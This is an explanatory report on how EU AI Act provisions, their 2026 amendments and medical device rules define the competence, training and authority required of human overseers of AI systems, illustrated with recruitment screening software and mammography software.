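# How regulations define the competence a human overseer of AI must have

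## What a human overseer is and what the rules ask of one

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system at work, or review its output, and step in when something goes wrong. Laws and official guidance in several fields now require it where organisations use AI in decisions about people's health, credit, jobs or public benefits. The usual reason is that some risk remains after engineers have tested and corrected a system, and an attentive person can catch part of what they missed. Even an attentive person will catch little without understanding the task, so many of the rules also set conditions on who can be an overseer. In some fields the overseer must hold a professional licence. In others the rules require competence or training but define it with little more than a word such as "necessary" or "appropriate".

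### A recruiter and a ranked list

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one post and uses software to screen them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software works. The software first parses each CV, extracting structured information, such as degrees and past jobs, from free text. It then turns the CV and the job description into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. Next it scores each applicant, either by using a large language model's recommendation or by measuring how close the two vectors are, often with cosine similarity. This is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when the vectors a and b point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software ranks the applicants by score and passes a shortlist, say the top 20, to a recruiter, who makes the final decision.

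The recruiter is the *overseer*, the natural person whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system's operation or review its outputs, and to intervene when needed. The software company is the *provider*, which builds the system or has it built, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employer is the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority. Provider and deployer are terms from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and are defined in full in the European Commission's text of Article 3. An employer that builds its own screening tool and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

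The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, include almost exactly this case. A tool compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, labels such as "high fit" and lists such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review, override or supplement the results. The Commission still classes the tool as a *high-risk AI system*, a category for which the Act sets detailed requirements, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A provider cannot avoid this classification by adding a human reviewer. Human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the tool's own task is narrow or preparatory. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once the tool is classed as high-risk.

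To oversee the software, the recruiter needs three things that are easily confused: competence, training and authority. *Competence* is the ability to notice wrong outputs, interpret correct ones and act suitably. The recruiter might notice that the software has ranked an experienced engineer low because it misread a CV with an unusual layout, a known difficulty in parsing. The recruiter should also understand that a similarity score of 0.82 is not an 82% chance that the applicant will do the job well. *Training* is instruction or practice that aims to produce competence, and a person can complete it without becoming competent. *Authority* is the power, formal and practical, to disregard, override or stop the system. A recruiter who is allowed to override the ranking, but whose manager wants the shortlist cleared by noon, has only the formal power.

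The failure that worries regulators most is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Researchers documented it in aviation long before current AI, and the AI Act mentions it by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of the bias, and argue that this focus does not adequately address design and context as its causes. In the recruiter's case, the context includes the noon deadline, which the employer set and the software company may not know about.

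### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

A recruiter who signs off a shortlist is involved in the decision but is not necessarily overseeing the software. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate the two roles by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no invitation goes out until the recruiter approves it, the recruiter is a "gate", a necessary link in the chain that leads to the decision. If the software sends invitations by itself and the recruiter can cancel them, the recruiter is a "switch", outside the chain but able to redirect it. Baum and Laux see this as a difference in kind, though it can look small in practice. An influential scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels: at level 5 the computer acts once a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.

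Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone in the corrective position who is systematically prepared, is able to consciously monitor and intervene, and does so in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. By this definition, a recruiter who clicks "approve" on every name without judging any of them is part of the decision but does not oversee it. Many lawyers read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, as requiring a human to take part in the decision process, because it concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux conclude that a prepared person who can intervene effectively, as the AI Act seems to require, may protect applicants better than a human who merely takes part, a result they call counterintuitive.

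The definition fits the AI Act somewhat awkwardly. The passage on automation bias in the European Commission's text of Article 14 singles out systems that give recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons". The legislators evidently expected that the person who takes the decision would often be the overseer as well. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles and that sometimes nobody else is available. But they see a conflict, because someone who must keep the process moving is badly placed to view it critically. They propose adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation and designing the system to show where the operator's judgment disagrees with independent benchmarks.

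A rule that checks only an overseer's professional skill does not test whether they can tell when the software has gone wrong. A good recruiter, for example, is competent to choose among applicants but may not notice such a failure.

### Three oversight tasks

To compare rules, it helps to divide the corrective role further into three jobs: approving each output, monitoring a running system in order to step in, and examining the system itself. A person can be good at one of these and unable to do another.

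An overseer who approves outputs mainly needs to know the subject matter. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe hiring software, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, that transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and the errors can lower a suitable applicant's rating. A hiring manager decides whether each rating is usable, with the help of a tool that warns of bad audio and high word error rates. If a rating is not usable, the manager ignores it and assesses the applicant independently. The manager needs training in personnel selection, some understanding of how transcription fails, and time. Gaube and colleagues note that with many applicants and little time, bad ratings may go unnoticed.

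Case-by-case approval also misses some errors. The recruiter with a shortlist of 20 can notice a weak applicant whom the software ranked too high, but will not see a strong applicant in 250th place without looking beyond the shortlist. Checking applicants one at a time does not reveal patterns across them either, because every score might look defensible while the average for one group drifts downwards.

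Monitoring a running system is more like control-room work. Baum and Laux give the example of a safety operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and intervenes when something looks wrong. In recruitment, the equivalent would be a person who watches software that automatically sends rejections and who can stop it. This work requires sustained attention, a sense of what normal operation looks like, and readiness to act quickly. People are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, as Gaube and colleagues note from earlier research on automation, and knowing a lot about recruitment does little to change that.

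Examining the system itself, before or during use, is more like auditing. In the hiring example, a technician tracks technical benchmarks and fairness measures across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness problem. Either of them may stop the evaluation software, whereas the hiring manager's listed power is to set aside a rating. The three have different training. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles, they also found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

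Examination can include setting boundaries in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops this idea for AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, on the grounds that reacting to their behaviour as it happens has structural limits. The overseer decides what the agent may do, inspects how it behaved and revises the boundaries. Who should do this work is unsettled. The paper suggests that it could fall to the deployer, which would then need someone who can foresee how an agent might fail.

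### Four ways to specify competence

A legislator who wants competent overseers can write the requirement in roughly four ways, and the recruiter's employer would experience each of them differently.

A rule by *credential* allows only people with a given licence or qualification, such as a recognised certificate in personnel selection, to oversee the system. An inspector can check a certificate in a minute. But it shows only what its holder could do when it was awarded, and it usually covers skill in the profession generally, not skill in working with this software.

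A rule by *input* prescribes the hours or content of training. For example, it might require the employer to give each recruiter eight hours of training on the screening tool, including its known errors. Compliance is again easy to document, and the training can at least cover the right system, but completing it doesn't prove that the recruiter learned anything.

A rule by *outcome* requires measured performance. The employer could run a *seeded-error test*, which puts known wrong outputs among a recruiter's cases and counts how many the recruiter catches. Of the four, this rule comes closest to competence as defined above, but the choice of measure matters. If the software is wrong on 10 applicants in 100, a recruiter who overrules it every time catches all 10 errors but also overturns 90 correct results. So the rule would need to limit false alarms as well as misses. It would also need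 to specify the goal of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and the much harder goal of having the human and system together outperform either alone.

An *open standard* requires competence that is "necessary", "appropriate" or "sufficient" and lets the organisation decide what that means. The AI Act sets an open standard for overseers, who must have "the necessary competence, training and authority" under the European Commission's text of Article 26. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not competence or human oversight. There is a decent argument for an open standard, since the same words have to cover a recruiter, a radiologist and a border guard. However, two employers can read those words very differently and both believe that they comply.

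Open standards may also turn into input rules once organisations have to prove compliance. One example is the AI Act's provisions on *AI literacy*, its term for the general skills and knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way. These provisions concern staff in general and are separate from the duty to assign a competent overseer. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guidance on the literacy provision (Article 4) as it stood before the Act was amended in 2026, required neither standardised training nor an external certificate, but recommended that organisations keep good records of their measures. The legal standard was a level of knowledge, but the law firm Linklaters, in *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, reported the Commission's view that firms had no general duty to measure what employees know and that an internal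 record of attendance was enough.

The table below places four regimes on this grid, though only roughly, and most regimes combine methods. Three terms in the table need defining. An *intended user* is the kind of person a medical device is designed for, whose knowledge the manufacturer must take into account. *Human factors validation* is a test in which representative users perform a device's critical tasks to show that they can use it safely. *Effective challenge*, in US bank guidance, is critical analysis of a model by objective experts who can bring about changes to it.

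| Regime | Main way of specifying competence | Other elements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Open standard | Input (training) |
| Medical device rules | Credential, where the intended user is a licensed professional | Outcome (human factors validation) |
| Banking and trading rules | Open standard (effective challenge) | Credential (licences for some trading staff) |
| Government purchasing and use | Open standard | Input (training as a condition) |

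The outcome entry for medical devices should be read with caution, because human factors validation shows that a sample of users can operate the device but not whether the particular doctor who later relies on it can.

### Testing, compliance and the limits of oversight

Each of these regimes raises the questions of whether anyone can test the requirement, how organisations meet it in practice, and what happens when the overseer cannot evaluate the system.

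Testing is hardest where the standard is open-ended. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and effective oversight, notes that outsiders can see whether a company assigned and trained someone, but calls such procedure "a poor proxy" for that person's real ability to override the system. Technical standards could in principle supply the missing detail. Under the AI Act, following a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. The high-risk rules for recruitment software apply from 2 December 2027.

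The AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and they can meet the requirement of "necessary competence" in very different ways. The recruiter's employer might rely on a human resources degree, send staff to the software company's webinar, or test them every quarter on deliberately planted errors. These options differ in cost and in how well they protect applicants.

For some systems, no available person may be competent in the required sense. Punzi and colleagues, who are academics and staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examine recruitment software that a company builds on another firm's closed language model. The company may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, and the employer using the software may then struggle to oversee it meaningfully. More training for the recruiter would not supply the missing information. With AI agents, the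 obstacle is partly speed and visibility. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the AI Act for assuming that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. In such cases an organisation could give up the system, confine it to tasks that people can check, or move the oversight to an earlier stage. It could also leave a named person responsible without the means to prevent harm, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

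## The EU AI Act: a duty to assign a competent person

The AI Act splits responsibility for the overseer between two organisations. The provider must build a system that a person can oversee and must write instructions for it, and the deployer must assign the person who oversees it. In the recruitment example, the employer knows the recruiter but depends largely on the software company for information about the ranking, including how it tends to fail, and the software company never meets the recruiter. The Act does not define the competence the recruiter needs, and neither organisation is well placed to define it alone.

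### What the provider must supply

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software could show a warning next to every CV it had trouble parsing, and the deployer could have a recruiter read a random sample of rejected CVs every week.

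Article 14(4) then lists five things an overseer must be able to do with the system. The right-hand column applies them to the recruiter.

| Point | What the provider must enable the overseer to do | The recruiter's case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect anomalies | Know that unusual layouts cause parsing errors, and notice when they do |
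| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a ranked list invites agreement |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | Understand that the top-ranked applicant may still be unsuitable if the whole field is weak |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite an applicant from outside the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Pause the screening and hold the applications for manual review |

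Points (a) to (c) concern knowledge and judgment, while (d) and (e) concern the power and the technical means to act. Together they are the closest the Act comes to defining an overseer's competence. However, they require only that the provider deliver a system that enables these things "as appropriate and proportionate". If the software company explains automation bias clearly and the recruiter has forgotten about it a month later, the company has still complied with Article 14. The list also sets no level of performance, such as the share of misread CVs that an overseer should notice.

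Much of what a recruiter can know about the software comes from the provider's instructions for use. The minimum contents, set out in the European Commission's *Article 13*, include the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that can affect accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also describe the oversight measures. Providers must report how the system performs for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and must help deployers interpret the output only "where applicable". A recruiter who checks one applicant at a time cannot see how hiring software performs for different groups, so a provider that left this information out would need a good reason.

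The list in Article 13 does not include the overseer's qualifications. A provider can include them among the oversight measures, and a careful one probably will. A demanding requirement, such as a certificate in personnel selection and two days of practice with the software, makes the product harder to sell, but it also gives the provider a defence if an unqualified recruiter later misses an error.

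Sometimes the provider lacks the information, as in Punzi and colleagues' example of a company that builds on another firm's closed language model. Under Article 25(4), the two firms must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The agreement has to reflect "the generally acknowledged state of the art", so it cannot supply explanations of the model that nobody has. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by large fines.

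An employer can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose a chatbot's provider has clearly excluded recruitment from its intended uses, but an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. The employer has then changed the chatbot's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. According to the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, a deployer that does this may take on the provider's obligations. Those would include designing the system for oversight, which an ordinary employer is unlikely to be able to do.

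### What the deployer must do

In the European Commission's text, Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers who "have the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. Because overseers must "have" competence, sending a recruiter on a suitable course is not enough if the recruiter still cannot interpret the system's scores. On paper, at least, this requirement is about the person, unlike Article 14, which is about the system.

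The Act does not explain "support". For a recruiter, it would make sense for this to include enough time for each applicant, access to the original CVs and a contact at the software company who can answer questions.

No provision defines "necessary" either, but recital 91 partly explains it. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give its reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves.) In the wording reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, overseers should have "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", along with the training and authority to properly carry out the instructions for use and oversee the system. Competence therefore depends on the system, and the same recruiter may be competent to oversee one screening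 tool but not another. The recital also makes AI literacy part of competence, but "adequate" is no more precise than "necessary".

The most workable reading combines the two articles, so that an overseer has the necessary competence if they can do what Article 14(4) lists with the system they oversee and in the deployer's circumstances. An inspector could then ask the recruiter to name the tool's known weaknesses, explain a score and show how to overrule it. But this reading is inferred from the Act's structure, and it leaves open how well the recruiter must do these things. A draft European standard on human oversight and a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency offer more detail, though neither is binding.

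Under Article 26(3), deployers remain free to decide how to use their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. Article 26(1) also obliges deployers to use the system in accordance with its instructions. An employer's freedom to decide what competence means therefore depends on those instructions. If they call for a second reader for every rejected applicant, the employer can choose who does the reading and how to prepare them, but it cannot drop the second reader. The employer decides almost everything if the instructions don't cover the overseer's competence.

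Other duties in Article 26 also depend on a competent overseer. Deployers must monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents and, in some cases, suspend its use. They can't report a problem or suspend the system in response unless someone recognises the problem. Under Article 26(5), the Act treats the monitoring duty of banks and other financial institutions as fulfilled if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law. This provision covers only monitoring, so a bank that uses a high-risk credit-scoring system must still assign competent people under Article 26(2).

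### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification systems require more than one competent person. Article 3 defines *remote biometric identification* as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A typical example is a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the oversight measures must ensure that the deployer doesn't act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the competence, training and authority that Article 26(2) requires of any overseer.

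The second person adds more when the two checks are more independent. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of false matches. If their errors are correlated, the probability is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each checker's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, so the second check stops fewer than half of the errors that pass the first. Some correlation is likely because both people look at the same blurred image and perhaps at the same similarity score. The legislators seem to have wanted independent checks, since they used the word "separately". But Article 14(5) does not expressly require, for example, that the second checker be unaware of the first one's verdict.

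Under the exception, deployers do not need two checkers in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception depends on a law, so a police force cannot decide this for itself. It could still cover a large share of the technology's use, because police and border authorities are among the most obvious users. These authorities would still have to assign at least one competent overseer under Article 26(2). Article 26(10) also bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event.

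### The rewritten duty on AI literacy

Article 4 covers far more people than Article 26. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk, and to everyone who operates or uses AI on their behalf. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among these people, but only "to their best extent". Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that text from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

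Organisations must still take into account what their staff already know, the context in which they will use the AI and the people on whom they will use it. The Commission and the member states must now support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

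The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in recital 8. They wrote that stakeholders' experience had shown that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit all types of providers and deployers, and that data indicated it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. They also thought that organisations should make AI literacy a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions.

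These reasons are not entirely convincing. The old duty was less stringent than the recital suggests, because "to their best extent" already excused an organisation that had tried hard and fallen short. Linklaters also reported the Commission's view that firms had no general duty to measure what employees know. Recital 8 contains no figures for the burden. Its particular concern is smaller enterprises, but the relief extends to every organisation, including large employers with high-risk systems. The legislators could have limited the relief to smaller companies, as they did elsewhere in the same regulation, for example by letting such companies submit simplified technical documentation.

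A practical objection is that organisations can hardly breach a duty that sets no required level. An employer that shows all its staff the same one-hour video has taken a measure, even if nobody learned anything from it. The employer might still be in breach, since showing recruiters and warehouse workers the same video takes no account of their different knowledge or uses of AI. But an authority would have to criticise the employer's choice of measure and could not rely on the staff's failure to learn.

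Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has updated its guidance to reflect the new text. It advises that organisations may choose their own measures, as long as their decisions are "plausible and understandable". They need not appoint an AI officer or guarantee specific levels of literacy. The regulator suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the particular systems in use, and finally training people for their roles. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. This would presumably matter most in a claim for damages, where having held a course might be a weak defence.

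Some training providers also support the amended duty. The German course platform AI Campus welcomed the outcome in *EU AI Act* (2026) because legislators had adjusted Article 4 pragmatically instead of removing it.

### Whether the change weakens the duty to assign a competent overseer

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not change the text of Article 26, but it may have weakened Article 26(2) indirectly, because recital 91 describes an overseer's competence partly in terms of AI literacy. If an employer no longer has to ensure any level of literacy, it might argue that an "adequate" level is whatever its Article 4 measures produce.

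The change also removed the basis for some useful advice. *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, explained that under the old Article 4, high-risk uses such as recruitment needed more comprehensive and context-specific training. It said that relying on user manuals was unlikely to meet the required "sufficient level", which the legislators have now deleted.

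The employer's position is legally weak, though. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level begins "This obligation", which refers to Article 4. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence and contains no softening phrase such as "support the development of". It is also the more specific rule, since it concerns only people whom a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system, whereas recital 8 justifies the change by the variety of organisations subject to Article 4. The legislators also considered Article 26 in the same regulation, where they included it among the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and they could have lowered its requirement then. The advice from CMS is still a reasonable reading of Article 26(2), since a recruiter who has only been handed the manual probably lacks the necessary training.

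The change has more effect where Article 26(2) does not apply. The recruiter's employer has no duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer until 2 December 2027. For about 16 months after the amendment, the softened Article 4 is therefore the Act's only rule on what the recruiter should know. It is also the only such rule, with no end date, for staff who use high-risk systems but are not assigned to oversee them.

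The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into a section of the Act's annexes to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 26 is not one of them. The Commission must write equivalents of many of the Act's requirements into the machinery rules, but recital 42, which lists the provisions to carry over, does not include Article 26 either. A factory that uses a machine with a high-risk AI safety component will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer, though workplace safety law may require one.

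For medical devices and several other regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law gives equivalent or higher protection. Article 26 is not among those articles, so a hospital would keep its duty to assign competent people even if the Commission relieved the manufacturer of part of Article 14.

### Which systems the duty covers, and from when

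Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, an employer cannot avoid Article 26 by pointing out that people make the final decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the type of human involvement can help a provider qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3), for example by showing that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. An exempt system is not high-risk, so Article 26 does not apply to it. If a provider successfully argues that people do the important work, the duty to make sure those people are competent would therefore no longer apply. The provider must document its assessment before placing the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see it. The draft guidelines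 on classification are not binding. Consultation on them was open until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and other guidance and in setting up national authorities.

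Many systems already on the market may stay outside the rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore use a screening tool first sold in November 2027 without any duty under Article 26(2), as long as the provider did not significantly change its design. Under Recital 39, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so an employer that bought the same unchanged tool in 2029 would apparently be exempt too.

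Before the amendment, the cut-off was 2 August 2026. The legislators tied it to the new application date, which exempted another 16 months' worth of recruitment tools. How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change, which is harder to say for software than for a physical machine. If a provider retrains its ranking model every quarter, it is unclear which update, if any, would end the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

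### Fines, enforcement and the missing guidelines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99(4) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For a deployer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The 2026 amendment made the lower figure the maximum for *small mid-caps*, fairly small companies that have outgrown the official category of small and medium-sized enterprises, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million. Article 4 is not listed in Article 99(4), and member states set their own penalties for most breaches of it.

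National market surveillance authorities will supervise most deployers. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for some systems, chiefly those built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's own developer or a company in the same group, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Its responsibility extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. (Within this remit it can impose fines up to the Article 99(4) ceiling for a breach of any applicable provision, which would include Article 4.)

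Suppose the developer of a language model sells a hiring tool built on it to an unrelated employer. The AI Office would examine whether the tool lets a recruiter notice and correct errors, while a national authority would examine whether the recruiter is competent to do so. If the recruiter missed obvious errors, each authority might need the other's findings to decide whether the fault lay in the tool's design or the employer's choice of recruiter. The Act partly addresses this by allowing a national authority that has good reason to suspect the provider to ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The AI Office must reply within four months on whether it intends to act.

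A breach of Article 26(2) will be easiest to prove when an employer has assigned nobody, or someone with no training. In less extreme cases, an authority would have to show that the overseer lacked the "necessary" competence, and the Act contains very little to measure that competence against.

The Commission could supply some of the missing detail. The amended Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and its draft of May 2026 described guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers as future work. The legislators set no deadline for the Article 26 guidelines, although they set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap between the Act and product law. Recital 40 calls only for the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time". Member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they lay down penalties, so its explanation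 of "necessary competence" would carry weight with national authorities, though it would not bind the courts.

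## Medical devices: licensed users and tests of the device with its users

An employer subject to Article 26 has to work out for itself what "necessary competence" means. Under medical device law, which is older, the manufacturer states who the device is for, and the device must be safe when those people use it. The authorities and professional bodies that license doctors and nurses are largely responsible for judging whether a particular one is competent.

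Some software reads mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, marks suspicious areas and scores each examination for the likelihood of cancer. The manufacturer might name radiologists who read mammograms as the intended users. Before the software goes on sale, an assessor considers whether such radiologists can use it safely. Nobody at that stage assesses the individual radiologists who will use it at a given hospital. To ensure that those individuals are competent, patients depend on medical licensing, specialist training and whatever checks the hospital makes.

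This division of labour has practical reasons. A manufacturer can't examine every doctor who will use its software, and requiring doctors to get a certificate for each device in a hospital would take too much time away from patients. But a medical licence, like other credentials, is limited evidence of competence, and a radiologist may have earned one long before this kind of software existed.

### The user in EU device law

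The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) defines a user as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. Annex I sets out the general safety and performance requirements, and its section 5 requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of *use error*, which is roughly when someone's action or failure to act while using the device leads to a result that neither they nor the manufacturer intended. In doing so, manufacturers must consider the intended users' technical knowledge, experience, education, training, and medical and physical condition, as well as where they will use the device.

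The manufacturer therefore has to design the device to suit its users' competence. If radiologists tend to read a score of 90 as a 90% chance of cancer, and the score means something else, the manufacturer has a design problem. Under Section 4 of the annex, it must address the problem first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through safety information and, where appropriate, user training. The manufacturer should therefore try to change the display before relying on a course to explain it, because a better display also helps radiologists who skipped the course or have forgotten it.

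Section 23 also requires the instructions for use to state any special training or qualifications that the user needs. The AI Act's list of minimum contents for instructions has no such item for the overseer, so device law is more specific on this point. However, the manufacturer decides whether its device needs special training.

The MDR does not affect national rules on which professionals or institutions may use certain devices. Some countries also regulate the organisations that operate devices. Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices, for example, allows only people with the necessary training, or the necessary knowledge and experience, to use them, but it defines "necessary" no better than the AI Act does. England's National Health Service instead requires a clinical safety officer.

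### How manufacturers test a device with its users

Manufacturers usually address use error through *usability engineering*, also called human factors engineering. The main international standard is IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in 2016. The two processes are similar, although what the FDA calls human factors validation is "summative evaluation" in the standard. (Some software that advises clinicians falls outside US device law if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but software that analyses medical images does not qualify.)

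The manufacturer begins by describing the users, their tasks and the setting. It divides users into groups if their differences could affect how they use the device. The mammography software might have two groups, radiologists who interpret the images and radiographers who take them and check that the software has processed them. Radiologists who read mammograms all week may also need to be in a separate group from those who read them one day a month. A manufacturer that puts all radiologists in one group could test mostly specialists and learn little about the others.

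The manufacturer then looks for *critical tasks*, which the FDA defines as tasks that would or could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if a user did them wrongly or not at all. It finds them by breaking the work into steps, watching and interviewing users, and studying complaints about similar products. With the mammography software, critical tasks would include noticing that the software failed to process an image and recognising a cancer that it did not mark.

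That second task matters most for oversight, but a manufacturer could easily leave it out of the test. Radiologists looked for cancers long before the software existed, so the manufacturer might treat a missed cancer as a matter of clinical judgment and test only buttons, labels and warnings. A device could then pass a usability test without anyone checking whether its users notice wrong outputs.

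During development, the manufacturer tries out prototypes on small numbers of users and corrects what confuses them. It then runs a validation test of the final design in realistic conditions. Participants should represent the real users and not be the manufacturer's employees. They should get about the same training as real users, and then have time to forget some of it before the test. They perform the critical tasks without help while observers record errors, close calls and difficulties. Participants are interviewed afterwards about what they think went wrong.

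Finally, the manufacturer analyses each error and its cause. Suppose two radiologists overlook a message that one image is missing. If the message was in small grey type, the manufacturer should probably change the design and test it again. There is no general pass mark, such as 95% of tasks completed correctly. One error may require a redesign if it could be fatal, while several may be acceptable if they could do little harm or if no further change would reduce the risk.

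### What fifteen participants can show

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, which means at least 30 people for the mammography software's two groups. IEC 62366-1 sets no fixed number. The FDA's figure draws on an experiment in which a researcher gave 60 people a usability test of ordinary office software and took random samples from the results. Samples of five people revealed 85% of the known problems on average, but one sample revealed only 55%. Samples of 15 revealed 97% on average and never less than 90%.

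Those percentages may not carry over to a medical device, because they depend on how common each problem is. If a user makes a given error with probability p, and participants act independently, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 15 participants this gives:

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that it appears at least once among 15 participants |
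|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Fifteen people are thus enough to find a design fault that causes one user in five to make an error, but too few to find most of the rarer errors or to measure an error rate precisely. Even if all 15 perform a task without error, the true error rate could be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05.

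The same arithmetic applies to differences between people. If one radiologist in 20 accepts almost everything the software suggests, a sample of 15 has a 46% chance of including no such radiologist. The manufacturer could then report that the test found no problem, and a hospital could still put such a radiologist on duty. Measuring how often doctors accept wrong outputs takes a controlled trial with many more cases.

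The test conditions also differ from a working day. Participants know they are being watched, and they may see three software errors in an hour. A radiologist at the end of a long list may not have seen an error for weeks and has less reason to expect one.

Still, a good validation test provides evidence, before the device reaches patients, that the design does not mislead a typical trained user. The AI Act does not expressly require a comparable test of recruitment software with recruiters.

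### When the AI Act applies as well

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply on top of the MDR from 2 August 2028. They cover AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing's commentary *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* puts the vast majority of AI-enabled devices in this category.

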